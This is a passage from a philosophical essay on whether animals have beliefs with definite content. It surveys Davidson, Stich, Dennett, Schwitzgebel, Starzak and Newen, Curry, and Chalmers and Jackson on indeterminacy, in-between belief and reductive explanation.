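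Davidson asks us to suppose that the oak is also older than every other tree in view. Does the dog then believe that the cat climbed the oldest tree around? We could ask a person, but it is hard to see what the dog could do that would favour either description. Davidson doubts that the dog can even believe that the thing in front of it is a tree. To believe this, it would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. He doesn't think any particular one of these beliefs is essential, but without a good number of them there is no reason to say that the dog is thinking about trees.

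Davidson makes a similar point about people, using the example of ancients who are said to have believed that the earth was flat. We think of the earth as a large, cool body that circles a hot star. If the ancients believed nothing of the kind, Davidson asks, is it certain that they were thinking about the earth? He thinks someone can be clearly wrong about a thing only if they are right about much else concerning it. Stich agrees that a belief's content depends on the beliefs surrounding it, but he thinks the relevant test is whether we share those beliefs, not whether they are true.

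Malcolm's dog is mistaken however we answer Davidson's questions. Whether it thinks the cat is up the oak, up the oldest tree or up the thing it is pawing at, the cat isn't there. A supervaluationist could therefore say it is simply true that the dog has made a mistake, because this is true on every acceptable description of what the dog believes. If so, the content of a belief can be indeterminate in some respects but not in those that explain what the dog does.

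### Belief reports as comparisons with ourselves

Stich later changed his mind about the question being moot. In *A Content Theory of Belief* (1983), he argues that to say what someone believes is to compare their state of mind with one we might be in ourselves. If I say "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury", I am acting a part. I say the last four words without asserting them, and claim that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would have led me to assert them sincerely. Stich quotes W. V. Quine, who called this sort of report "an essentially dramatic act" and remarked that we make such reports even about a mouse.

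Beliefs can be similar in their causes and effects, in the other beliefs held with them, or in what they refer to. The conversation determines which of these matters, as it does with other comparisons. In a discussion of climate, the Soviet Union was more like Canada than Cuba, but in a discussion of politics, it was more like Cuba.

Stich's example of Mrs. T shows how this works. She once believed that President McKinley was assassinated. After a long illness she still says so, but she has forgotten almost everything else that would give the words a meaning for her. Most of us would say that she no longer believes it, although there was no moment when she stopped. Now suppose she thinks that her husband is getting electric shocks. To stop them, she must press a red button if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he was not. She rushes to the red button, and it is very tempting to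 say she does so because she believes McKinley was assassinated. Her memory has not improved, but now we care about what she infers and does, and in that respect her state is still like ours.

The same thing happens with Fido, who chases a squirrel down an alley, loses sight of it, and barks at the foot of an oak. We can explain the barking by saying that he believes the squirrel is up the tree. But this explanation sounds wrong once a skeptic asks whether Fido would have behaved differently if he had been chasing a machine that looked and smelled like a squirrel, and whether he even knows that squirrels are animals. Stich invents the word "furrel" for anything Fido can't tell from a squirrel. If Fido chases a furrel that isn't a squirrel, does he wrongly believe it is a squirrel, or rightly believe it is a furrel? Stich thinks our everyday way of talking about minds gives no comfortable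 answer.

So the sentence "Fido believes that the squirrel is up the tree" can be true in one conversation and false in another, even if both are about the same dog at the same moment. Likewise, "the mouse believes that the food is on the left" may be plainly true when the question is which way the mouse will run, but false when the question is whether it can tell food from things that merely taste like food.

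The less a creature is like us, the fewer the conversations in which our sentences can describe what it believes. The same is true of some people. Stich mentions a patient who insisted that he was Jesus Christ and also a heap of dung, and thinks that no ordinary sentence comfortably captures what such a man believes.

On this account, belief reports need not always be vague. When an art expert says that a forgery is very similar to a Rembrandt, the setting calls for a strict comparison, so the expert would not have said this if the forger had left out the sitter's earrings. What a mouse believes is indefinite only when the conversation doesn't settle which similarities matter, or how much similarity is enough. If it seems odd that what a mouse believes should depend on who is talking about it, Stich can reply that the mouse stays the same and only what we claim about it changes.

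### Beliefs without a that-clause

The objection from Stich and Davidson has never been rebutted, according to Glock (2020), in *Determinacy of content*. He reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. It is empty to say that an animal has beliefs unless something counts as its believing one specific content rather than another.
2. Nothing counts as this, because animals have no language.
3. Therefore it is empty to say that animals have beliefs.

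If only the first premise is false, animals may take things to be so even though nothing settles what they take to be so. Someone who wants to show that these attitudes have definite content must also show that the second premise is false.

Starzak and Newen argue that we can recognise belief without first working out its content. When certain ants smell oleic acid, which dead ants give off, they carry the source of the smell out of the nest. Knowing that an ant has smelled the acid is enough to predict almost exactly what it will do. But you can't predict what Harry will do from his belief that the sun is shining alone. He may go to the beach to get a tan, or stay at home to avoid skin cancer. If a mouse can use what it has stored about a maze as flexibly as Harry uses his belief, we have reason to think it has something like beliefs, whatever their contents are.

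This is a good way to defend attributing the attitude, but it still relies partly on content. To check whether the mouse uses the same information for different purposes, we need at least a rough idea of what the information is. Starzak and Newen are aware of this problem, and treat the rough description as a working guess that researchers can use to choose which animals to study more closely.

Carruthers objects to the demand that we state an animal's belief in a that-clause. Suppose an ape pokes a stick into a mound to get termites. We may doubt that she thinks of them as termites, since she may not distinguish them from ants or know that they reproduce. Carruthers argues that we can accept that she has a thought without being able to think it ourselves, just as Einstein may have had thoughts that nobody else could grasp. He suggests describing the ape's belief from the outside, by saying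 that she believes, of the termites in the mound, that they are there. Experiments can then show which things she treats as alike and how much she knows about them.

The comparison with Einstein is of limited help because Einstein could state his thoughts in his own words, even if nobody else understood them, whereas the ape can't state hers. Carruthers shows that a belief need not fit any sentence of ours, but he has not shown that the ape's belief has one definite content, because several contents might fit his outside description. Stich's list of what sets off Fido's reaction to bones is also an outside description. Stich concludes from it that we can't state what Fido believes, whereas Carruthers concludes that we don't need to.

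### Definite contents that sentences can't express

Jacob Beck (2019) offers an explanation of why we can't say precisely what animals think, even though we have good evidence that they do think. In his view, their thoughts have a different structure from our sentences, so we can approximate them in words but never translate them exactly. He compares the problem to describing the *Mona Lisa*, though he doesn't mean that animals think in pictures. Saying that it shows a smiling woman doesn't distinguish it from many other paintings, and listing the colour of every dot would describe the dots rather than the woman it depicts.

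Suppose a mouse stores the distance to the food as the strength of a signal in its brain, with a stronger signal for a longer distance. The signal could represent something definite even if "the food is 80 centimetres away" is too exact to capture it and "the food is quite far away" is too loose.

Beck thinks we have the same trouble with some of our own thoughts. Starzak and Newen quote him as saying that we distort the contents of our more basic mental representations when we put them into words. If he is right, the lack of a sentence that captures what an animal believes is a poor reason to deny that it has a definite belief.

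But a different structure doesn't guarantee a definite content. The signal in the mouse's brain could represent how far away the food is, how long the run will take, or how tiring it will be, and in an ordinary maze these vary together. Beck's account explains why we could not express a definite content if there were one, but we need a further argument to show that there is one.

Others doubt that animal thoughts are so unlike sentences. Porot's *The Lower Bounds of Belief* cites a study that tested whether baboons can combine a concept with negation, as we do in "not red". If some animals can do this, at least some of their thoughts may be easier to put into words than Beck suggests. Crelier (2020) argues that we can express animal thoughts in language, and that progress in research on animal minds presupposes this.

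### Narrowing down what an animal believes

Glock accepts that crediting animals with beliefs would be empty if nothing made them beliefs in one thing rather than another, but he denies that only language can fix what a belief is. A creature without language can still be aware of a thing in one way and not another, and we can work out which by ruling out contents that don't fit its needs and abilities. Malcolm's dog has no use for the ages of trees and presumably no way of telling them, so we can rule out that it thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight.

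This is a direct answer to Davidson's example, but it will often leave several candidates for what the animal believes. The dog may think of the oak as a tree, as a thing that cats climb, or as that tall thing. Glock accepts some uncertainty but thinks we can still credit animals with beliefs. In his earlier *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), he held that even our simplest descriptions of animal thoughts fit poorly, because our words have connections that go beyond anything the animal does. He therefore keeps much of the content of animal beliefs, but not all the precision that a that-clause suggests.

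Starzak and Newen add that we don't demand such precision with people. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a boy called Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother says he thinks that the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy doesn't know that his teacher is Mexican, but her report still explains why he is crying. This shows that a report can be useful without matching how the believer thinks. The example doesn't fully answer Stich, though, because Davy knows what a teacher is and what it is to be strict, and Stich doubts that Fido has any of the concepts in our reports about him.

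Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a more detailed account of how behaviour can narrow down content. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, we have no reason to say that it wants or believes anything, since the chemical fully explains the waving. But suppose that an animal runs, climbs or swims on different occasions, prompted by different sights, sounds and smells, and the only thing these occasions have in common is that the animal could do something to get food. Then we need the idea of getting food to describe the pattern, and this entitles us to use that idea when we say what the animal thinks.

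Bennett applies this to an animal that snaps up flies and sometimes a bit of bark blowing past in the wind. The animal might always think it is getting a fly, and sometimes be wrong, or it might always think, correctly, that it is getting something small and dark. Daniel Dennett had argued that we can decide between these only by asking what the behaviour evolved to do. Bennett replies that we can look at what else the animal does. If it also catches flies in other ways, but passes up every other chance to eat bark, it is after flies and was wrong about the bark.

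Sometimes nothing about how an animal behaves, or would behave, in various surroundings favours its believing P over its believing Q. Bennett asks whether the animal must still believe one or the other, although we can never know which. Dennett says no, and Bennett agrees. They think an animal's beliefs depend on this actual and possible behaviour, so in such cases there is nothing left to make either answer right. Bennett says he has no idea how common these cases are.

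A representational realist need not accept this. If beliefs are inner representations, a representation's structure or history might give it one content rather than another, even if the difference never affected what the animal did. Suppose the mouse would behave the same way whether it believed there was food on the left or pellets on the left. Bennett and Dennett would say that neither description is uniquely correct. The realist can say that one of them may be, but must then explain what makes it so.

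## The view that belief comes in degrees and in-between cases

Stich repeated his son's answer, that animals have beliefs "a little bit", without arguing for it. Other philosophers argue for a similar view, that a creature can fit the description of a believer more or less well, and that a plain yes or no may leave out most of what we know about the creature.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett is an interpretivist, which means he thinks that to have a belief is to behave in a pattern that can be correctly interpreted as showing that belief. We interpret a creature this way by taking what he calls the intentional stance. We treat it as fairly rational, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. He contrasts this with the physical stance, in which we predict by applying the laws of physics,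 and the design stance, in which we assume that a thing will work as it is built to.

If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict at once from the intentional stance that he will duck. To predict this from the physical stance, you would have to trace the light from the brick to his eye and the signals along his nerves. Similarly, if you suppose that a mouse wants food and believes the food is on the left, you can predict that it will look for a way round a barrier, whatever movements that takes.

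Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that belief is more than a useful fiction, and uses the Game of Life to explain why. The game is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. You can calculate everything that happens from this rule. But some groups of five cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and shapes called eaters destroy them. Knowing this, you can often predict what will happen without calculating each cell, although stray debris may break a glider and make your prediction wrong.

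In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of such shapes, on a grid of roughly ten trillion cells. If you knew it was playing chess, you could predict its next move by working out which move would be good. You would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly, but otherwise you would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

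### When a pattern is real

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone can come up with that description. Imagine 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with some dots the wrong colour. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars takes very few, but the exceptions must then be listed. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, an efficient code needs about 73 bits for the exceptions. If a quarter are wrong, it needs about 730, which still saves something. If half are wrong, it saves nothing, and the bars are no longer a real pattern.

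The saving shrinks gradually as the noise grows, which gives one clear meaning to the idea that a creature can fit a pattern of belief to some degree. A mouse that acts as if the food is on the left in 19 trials out of 20 fits the pattern better than one that does so in 14. The test is lenient, though, since any saving is enough. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how real beliefs are on Dennett's account, and proposes a stricter test. A system fits a pattern well only if a short program can work out the interpretation from the system's physical states. This should exclude far-fetched interpretations that come mostly from the interpreter rather than from the system.

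Dennett and Fodor disagree about where the pattern comes from. Fodor thinks the brain contains a clean version of it, written in the language of thought, and that slips and distractions partly hide this version. Dennett made his bars in a similar way, by printing perfect bars and adding noise. But he also made similar bars by starting with blurry clusters of dots and repeatedly changing small groups of dots to match their majority colour. This produced fairly sharp edges that were not in the original. He thinks human beliefs may look sharp for a similar reason, because we express them in separate words. If so, we should expect a mouse's beliefs to look blurrier than ours.

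### Two interpretations and no deeper fact

Two people can find different patterns in the same dots. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. If they bet on the next dot, both can make money. Brown may say that his pattern is more real, but Jones can reply that his own is easier to use and has earned him just as much.

Dennett then imagines that Brown and Jones are interpreting a woman, Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs but sometimes make different predictions, such as whether she will order steak or lobster. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and neither can find anything in his mistakes that would help him improve. They might even disagree about whether she will kill herself. If she does, Brown was right, but Jones can treat his mistake as one of the errors he always expected to make, as Brown does when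 he is wrong about her dinner. Dennett concludes that both may have found real patterns, and that there may be no deeper fact about which interpreter has described her real beliefs.

Davidson compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement, because his two imagined interpreters, Brown and Jones, would sometimes bet on different outcomes. This indeterminacy also goes further than the one in Dennett's exchange with Bennett, where the rival descriptions fitted everything the animal would do.

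The story shows that this kind of indeterminacy is possible, but Dennett stipulates that neither man can improve his interpretation. In practice, someone who had been badly wrong about Ella would look for what he had missed, and might well find it. Experimenters can also design new trials to separate two interpretations of a mouse's behavior. But suppose one researcher treats the detours as the pattern and the wrong turns as noise, and says the mouse believes the food is on the left. Another treats the wrong turns as part of the pattern, and says the mouse has a habit that sometimes breaks down. If both kept predicting equally well through every new trial, then by Dennett's reasoning neither would have to be wrong.

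### Does belief depend on the observer?

If having a belief means being interpretable in a certain way, beliefs may seem to depend entirely on the interpreter. Dennett replies that we can choose which real pattern to use, but we can't choose which patterns exist or which interpretations succeed. Astrologers also find elaborate patterns in events, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. The mouse would take its detour even if nobody were watching.

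In *How Beliefs are like Colors*, Curry (2021) adds that a property can depend on a relation to some creature without being an illusion. Whether something is nutritious always depends on the creature eating it. Wood is nutritious for termites but not for people, and this isn't a matter of opinion. Curry thinks colours are similar, since a crocus that looks purple to us probably looks yellowish to bees. On this view, a creature has the beliefs we attribute to it in everyday life partly because of what it is disposed to do, think and feel, and partly because of how these dispositions fit an interpreter's idea of belief.

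Different interpreters may have different ideas of belief. In *Interpretivism and norms* (2020), Curry imagines a priest and a deacon who agree about everything a parishioner thinks, feels and does. The parishioner asks sceptical questions about the resurrection, but she goes to Mass every Sunday and recites the creed. The deacon says she doesn't believe in the resurrection, but the priest says she does, because he thinks taking part in the life of the Church is the surest sign of belief.

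Davidson would say at least one of them is mistaken, because the correct interpretation is the one that makes most sense of her as a rational person. Dennett would prefer whichever interpretation predicts her behaviour better, and would say there is no fact of the matter only if both predict it equally well. Curry thinks the two men interpreting her may both be right, each by his own model of what believing involves.

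It is then hard to say what the priest and the deacon disagree about, beyond how to use the word "believe" and how to counsel her. As in Stich's later account of belief reports, only the description of the person changes. Likewise, if one person's model of belief requires the ability to give reasons and another's requires only flexible action, both could be right about the same mouse.

### Schwitzgebel on in-between belief

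In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) defends dispositionalism, the view that to have a belief is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of that belief. He takes the idea from Gilbert Ryle, whose example was the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. People who believe this tend to say so, skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents, warn others and draw conclusions from it. Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to match such a cluster of dispositions closely enough, and that no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

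Someone can fail to show a disposition typical of a belief and still have the belief, if something excuses the failure. For example, a skater who believes that the ice is thin may keep quiet because he would enjoy watching the others fall in. But if someone lacks many of the typical dispositions and has no such excuse, it may be wrong to say that they have the belief and also wrong to say that they lack it. Schwitzgebel calls these in-between cases.

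In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a good comment than when a white student does, and her bias affects her grading. If we want to know which side she would take in a debate, we can say she believes the races are equally intelligent. If a black student wants to know whether to take her class, it is fair to say she doesn't believe it. Schwitzgebel thinks neither answer is right as a general description, just as a computer that works well except after printing is neither simply stable nor simply unstable.

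Other philosophers have given definite answers about what people like Juliet believe. Tamar Gendler holds that Juliet believes the races are equal, and that her biased reactions come from a more automatic kind of state, which Gendler calls "alief". David Hunter holds that Juliet believes what her actions suggest. Darrell Rowbottom's view implies that she switches between the two beliefs, and Brie Gertler's view implies that she has both at once.

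In Schwitzgebel's example, Geraldine sincerely denies to a friend that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but she sees through her son's own denials when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. If her belief switches with the situation, it is unclear what she believes while she is busy at work and not thinking about him. Saying that she is 60% confident doesn't solve the problem, because someone who is 60% confident about an election hesitates, whereas Geraldine is sure of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others.

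Schwitzgebel designed this account for people, but we can try it on the mouse. The mouse has some of the typical dispositions to act, but none to say where the food is, and perhaps few to draw conclusions from the fact that the food is there.

Schwitzgebel excuses people who are physically unable to act on a belief, but this excuse does not seem to cover the mouse's silence. A paralysed woman who believes that the food is on the left can still say so to herself, and would tell us if she recovered. Nothing similar seems true of the mouse. If speech and inference belong to the cluster, the mouse lacks a real part of it and is probably an in-between case.

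### Does "in-between" just restate the puzzle?

Calling the mouse an in-between case may not seem like progress, since we asked whether it has beliefs because it seemed neither a clear believer nor a clear non-believer. Schwitzgebel replies that the label is only a start, and that we should go on to say which dispositions the creature has and which it lacks. Once we have done that, he thinks "the case is closed", because there is no inner chalkboard where we might still find the belief written.

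Such descriptions are informative because people depart from the typical cluster in familiar ways. Schwitzgebel describes forgetting the telephone number of his old apartment. At first he could recite it easily, later he needed a prompt, and eventually he might only be able to pick it out from a list. You know what to expect if you hear that he would recognise the number but can't recall it, but you learn little from hearing that he half knows it. Similarly, a researcher learns more from hearing that a mouse uses a stored location to find new routes, but not to avoid danger, than from hearing that it "sort of" has a belief.

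Stich also describes where Fido's states resemble beliefs and where they don't. But he first concluded that our concept of belief doesn't settle whether Fido has beliefs, and later that science should do without the concept. Dennett and Schwitzgebel accept that the concept sometimes gives no definite answer, but they still use the typical pattern of belief as a standard of comparison. We can then say how Fido fits that pattern and how he departs from it, even if no that-clause states exactly what he thinks.

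A representational realist may object that it is a further question whether the creature has an inner representation that causes these dispositions. Schwitzgebel replies that such a representation might play only part of the causal role of a belief, so realists should expect in-between cases too. He thinks their theory doesn't require a belief to be either present or absent, and that it seems to only because of the metaphor of storing sentences in a "belief box".

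Extending the account to animals raises a more serious problem. Schwitzgebel says these clusters of dispositions are useful because people who have some of the dispositions usually have many of the others, and he admits the clusters would have little point if cases like Geraldine's were the norm. But every mouse lacks the parts of the human cluster that involve language. To describe mice well, we may need a cluster that mice could match.

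### Belief-like states in animals

Starzak and Newen propose three criteria for having beliefs:

- The animal has information that is sufficiently separate from its motives, and can combine it with other information and with different goals.
- The information has parts, which typically stand for things such as objects, properties or places.
- The animal notices new information, connects it with what it already knows about the same thing, and revises its view when the evidence changes.

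Animals can meet these criteria to different degrees. A piping plover with a nest nearby pretends to have a broken wing to lead predators away. It can learn that particular people are harmless, so it is somewhat flexible about what counts as a predator. But once it identifies a predator near the nest, it always responds with the same display. Starzak and Newen therefore think that its information about predators is not very belief-like.

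An animal's information may also be more belief-like on some subjects than on others. Vervet monkeys escape from each kind of predator in a particular way, but they use what they know about social relations for many purposes. Carruthers requires beliefs to be fully separate from desires, but Starzak and Newen find it more plausible that the separation evolved gradually.

Starzak and Newen's closest example to the mouse is a rat in a maze with eight arms. Rats can learn that if they find ordinary food in the second arm in the morning, they will find chocolate in the seventh at midday. To do this, they must track the kind of food, the place and the time, and they can learn new combinations of these. They can even treat one maze as two separate three-arm systems and ignore the other two arms. Starzak and Newen conclude that the rats have basic beliefs. A five-year-old's belief about the same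 maze would have the same parts, but many more connections to other beliefs.

The mouse at the barrier seems to meet all three criteria to some degree. It uses its information flexibly, though only to get food, and the information seems to include both food and a place. It also seems able to revise its view, since mice can learn a new feeding site, though those that Igata and colleagues tested were slow to settle on a new route.

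Starzak and Newen suggest that we can measure how belief-like an animal's states are by how flexibly it uses information. But there is more than one kind of flexibility. One animal might revise its information quickly but use it for a single purpose, while another revises it slowly but uses it for many. We can compare the two animals on each of the three criteria, but the criteria don't determine which animal is closer overall to having beliefs.

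### Minds that need different categories

Starzak and Newen already adjust their belief attributions to suit the believer. When we say that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, we don't mean that she can define "uncle". Curry (2023) goes further in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, arguing that different species can believe in different styles. We expect a person who believes that it is dinner time to complain in words, and a cat to whine and rub against our legs. A cat that does this may fit our model of feline belief very well but be only an in-between case under a stricter model that requires thinking about the concept of time.

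Curry also distinguishes the beliefs we attribute in everyday life from the beliefs some cognitive scientists posit as working parts of the mind. Everyday beliefs are patterns of dispositions, and Curry is confident that cats have them. Further research is needed to determine whether cats also have the kind cognitive scientists posit. If this is right, Schwitzgebel and the representational realists may both be correct, because they are describing different things. Realists can answer that everyday explanations are already about inner causes, as Stich thought when he explained why the man went to the refrigerator for beer. If so, the two uses of "belief" are harder to separate.

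In 1892, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule now known as Morgan's Canon. It says that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental capacity if we can fairly explain it by a lower one. Many later psychologists treated this as a ban on attributing minds to animals. Curry argues that Morgan only wanted researchers to consider other explanations before accepting the first that came to mind. Morgan did allow the higher explanation when there was independent evidence for it. The title of Curry's article compares the rule to a Quaker gun, a log that looks like a cannon and makes attackers think twice but can't hurt them.

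Morgan assumed, however, that mental capacities can be ranked on a single scale with human reasoning at the top. Any alternative to a humanlike explanation therefore had to be a simpler one. Curry rejects this ranking, so the alternative could also be a capacity that differs from ours without being a lesser version of it. For example, an animal might keep track of what others see without having any idea of what they believe.

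On this approach, someone studying the mouse should not assume that the mouse either believes as we do or merely has a habit. It might have some other attitude to places, for which we have no word. Curry doesn't say what such an attitude would be in mice, and accepts that researchers often have to start with human categories before finding out where those categories fail.

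## The case that vagueness does no harm to explanation

Chalmers (1996) argues in *The Conscious Mind* that lower-level facts have to settle a higher-level question only so far as the question has an answer. On his view, a complete account of a mouse's behaviour need not leave anything out just because it is indeterminate whether the mouse has beliefs. He also argues that no physical account can explain consciousness, but he thinks consciousness is almost the only exception.

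### Viruses and cups

Chalmers uses the example of a wombat that has had two children to show how physical facts fix higher-level ones. He thinks we can't imagine a world in which every particle is where it is in ours, throughout history, but the wombat never had those children, because the facts about the particles fix the facts about wombats. A being with unlimited memory and powers of calculation could work out the facts about wombats from the facts about particles.

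According to Chalmers, the physical facts can settle all the facts about life even if it is indeterminate whether viruses are alive. A critic might object that two theories could describe the world equally well, though one counts viruses as alive and the other does not. The physical facts would favour neither theory, so they would seem to leave a fact about life unsettled. Chalmers replies that if viruses really are alive, one of the theories is wrong, and the physical facts determine which. If it is indeterminate whether viruses are alive, there is no fact about it for the physical facts to settle.

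He says the same about a cup-shaped object made of tissues. Our concept of a cup doesn't settle whether it is one. We could call it a cup because of its shape, or decline to because it would be useless for tea, but we would learn nothing new about the object either way. These odd cases don't affect the ordinary ones. Even if it is indeterminate whether a computer virus is alive, a dog certainly is, and biologists can explain why.

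This is a convincing answer to the critic, but it shows only what follows if a question is indeterminate, not that any particular question is. For example, the vagueness of "alive" would not excuse a biologist who could not explain why dogs are alive.

### The argument stated formally

Let P be a complete description of the lower-level facts, including the laws of nature, and let M be the sentence "the mouse has beliefs". P entails M if it would be incoherent to suppose that P is true and M is not. Applied to the mouse, the argument makes three claims:

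- If M is determinately true, P entails M.
- If M is determinately false, P entails not-M.
- If M is borderline, P entails neither, and there is no further fact about M for P to entail.

To refute this, you would need something like two mice with the same brains, behaviour, history and surroundings, one of which determinately has beliefs and the other determinately lacks them. A single borderline mouse is not a counterexample, because an exact duplicate of it would be borderline too.

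The claim about borderline cases suits supervaluationists, who think that M is neither true nor false in such cases. Degree theorists can say instead that if M is true to degree 0.6, P entails that it is true to that degree.

Epistemicists have to reject the claim, because they think that even then there is a fact about M, though nobody can work it out. So they have to allow that an explanation can be complete even if we can't derive from it every fact it fixes. This seems a small concession, since we would be missing only the exact boundary of a word.

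### Why belief should be explainable

Beliefs are about things, a feature that philosophers call intentionality. Chalmers concludes that this does not raise a separate problem for physical explanation. Roughly, he thinks, to believe that the food is on the left is to be in a state that food on the left tends to cause. This state leads you to act appropriately for food being there, and it interacts suitably with your other beliefs and desires. These are all matters of cause and effect, so the lower-level facts should determine them.

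His main argument is that there is nothing else for a belief to be. He thinks we can arguably imagine someone physically just like you who has different experiences, but we can't imagine someone who shares your physical makeup, surroundings and experiences and believes something different.

He finds no existing theory entirely compelling, including those of Dennett, Dretske and Fodor, but hopes that a more sophisticated descendant will succeed. His confidence therefore comes from what we can and can't imagine, and someone who thinks definite content resists physical explanation will not share it.

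### A constructed example

The following example is invented, including what it says about the mouse's brain. Suppose there are exactly three admissible precisifications of "has beliefs":

- **Storage:** the creature stores information that guides what it does.
- **Flexibility:** it also combines this information with changing goals.
- **Reflection:** it can also recognise the information as true or false.

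Flexibility is close to what Carruthers requires for belief, and Reflection is close to what Davidson requires. We apply all three to an adult human, a mouse and a thermostat whose metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating.

| | Storage | Flexibility | Reflection | "It has beliefs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Determinately true |
| Mouse | Yes | Yes | No | Borderline |
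| Thermostat | No | No | No | Determinately false |

Suppose neuroscientists have found out how the mouse works. When it first found the food, the connections between certain cells changed, and these cells now steer it left. That explains how it meets Storage. Other cells signal hunger or fear, and these signals affect what the mouse does with the stored location, so it goes left when it is hungry but stays away if it has had a shock there. That explains how it meets Flexibility. If it finds the box empty, the connections change again and it starts to search, but nothing in its brain represents the old information as having been wrong. That explains why it fails Reflection.

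The human has similar mechanisms for storing information and using it flexibly, and another that lets her think about whether she was right. The thermostat's strip responds only to the present temperature and stores nothing, so it can do none of these three things.

We can now explain every "yes" and "no" in the table, but "the mouse has beliefs" is still borderline, because it is true on Storage and Flexibility and false on Reflection. We can also explain why it is borderline. The mouse's brain gives it two of the three features, and our use of the word "belief" doesn't settle whether having beliefs requires the third. Only the first part of this explanation comes from neuroscience, since the second is about how people talk.

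Davidson would object that Reflection is what belief requires, and Carruthers would say that it is too strict to be admissible. The mouse determinately has no beliefs if Davidson is right, and determinately has some if Carruthers is right. In either case the mechanisms entail the correct answer, so we don't have to settle the dispute to see that the lower-level facts are enough.

The example assumes that the mouse's brain can be described in terms of "information" and "goals". Someone who doubts that facts about cells can determine what a brain state is information about will also doubt that these mechanisms explain the entries in the table. That would be a serious problem, but it would arise even if "belief" were perfectly precise.

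### Entailment without a definition

Chalmers argues that P can entail that a creature has beliefs even though nobody has managed to define belief in lower-level terms. He gives an example from geometry. The equation 2x² + 3y² = 1 describes a slightly squashed circle. We have no exact definition of "round" in the everyday sense, but anyone who understands the word and can draw the curve will see that it is round.

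Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, make the same point about knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but it isn't knowledge.

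Edmund Gettier used cases like this to show that knowledge is more than justified true belief. Philosophers then spent four decades looking for a better definition, and none has won general acceptance. But you didn't need one to see that Smith lacks knowledge, because the description of his situation was enough to show it without using the word "know". Chalmers and Jackson add that we test definitions of knowledge against our judgments about such cases, so the judgments can't depend on having a definition first.

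They use this to defend a general thesis about what entails what. Their base has four parts:

- P, the facts and laws of microphysics.
- Q, the facts about conscious experience.
- T, a statement that this is all there is, which rules out extras such as angels.
- I, a marker that says "you are here" by identifying who you are and what time it is.

They argue that these together entail ordinary truths about things like water and life. A reasoner with unlimited powers could first work out how matter is arranged on a larger scale, how it behaves and how it looks, and then use this to work out where the water is.

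Chalmers and Jackson leave psychological truths out of the thesis they defend. They say in a footnote that they think the base entails truths about beliefs too, but they don't argue for this. So the lack of a definition is no reason to think that belief is inexplicable, but even if their argument succeeds for water, it doesn't show that belief can be explained in the same way.

They also discuss how scientists make vague words more precise. It may once have been indeterminate whether "rheumatism" meant a set of symptoms or the most common disease behind them. People came to use it for the symptoms, but could just as reasonably have used it for the disease. Scientists might likewise adopt Storage as the meaning of "belief". "Mice have beliefs" would then be true, but nobody would have learned or explained anything new about mice. Chalmers and Jackson give a similar warning about consciousness.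 If people some day use "consciousness" for something that physics can explain, it doesn't follow that physics can explain what we now mean by the word.

### Does explanation need entailment?

All this assumes that a reductive explanation has to entail what it explains. Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, deny this. They imagine giving someone a complete microphysical description of boiling water. If she doesn't know that water consists of molecules, she can't deduce that the description is of water boiling, because for all she knows the clear liquid in her own kettle is made of something else.

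Block and Stalnaker think that scientists identify heat with the energy of moving molecules for reasons of method, such as simplicity. In a passage that Wolfgang Schwarz quotes, they say that treating the two as different things is false but "not contradictory or conceptually incoherent". They also think that once we have accepted such an identity, it makes no sense to ask for an explanation of it, just as it makes no sense to ask why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens.

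Chalmers and Jackson reply that the woman with the description lacks only the "you are here" marker. If she learns that the description is of the liquid around her, she can work out the rest. They agree that we rely on simplicity to find out what the world is like, but they think we no longer need it once we have the complete facts. Someone who knew everything Clemens did, including what he published as "Mark Twain", could deduce that Clemens was Twain. If we had to accept an identity that we couldn't deduce, it would work like an extra law of nature connecting the lower level to the higher, and we would not have explained the higher level in terms of the lower.

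Elpidorou, in *Blocking the A Priori Passage*, sides with Block and Stalnaker. He accepts that people who understand the word "water" may be able to identify water from a description of a clear liquid that runs in rivers, but denies that they could identify it from a description of molecules. He thinks Chalmers and Jackson must be relying on unstated principles that connect the two descriptions. Similarly, most of us could say something about whether a mouse has beliefs if we heard that it remembers where the food is and uses this for several purposes, but few of us would know what to say if we were given a list of firing cells.

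Chalmers and Jackson's claim is about what an ideal reasoner could do, so it can be true even if ordinary speakers couldn't do it. But Elpidorou is right that someone has to get from facts about the cells to facts about the memory, and that step is most of the work of explaining the mouse.

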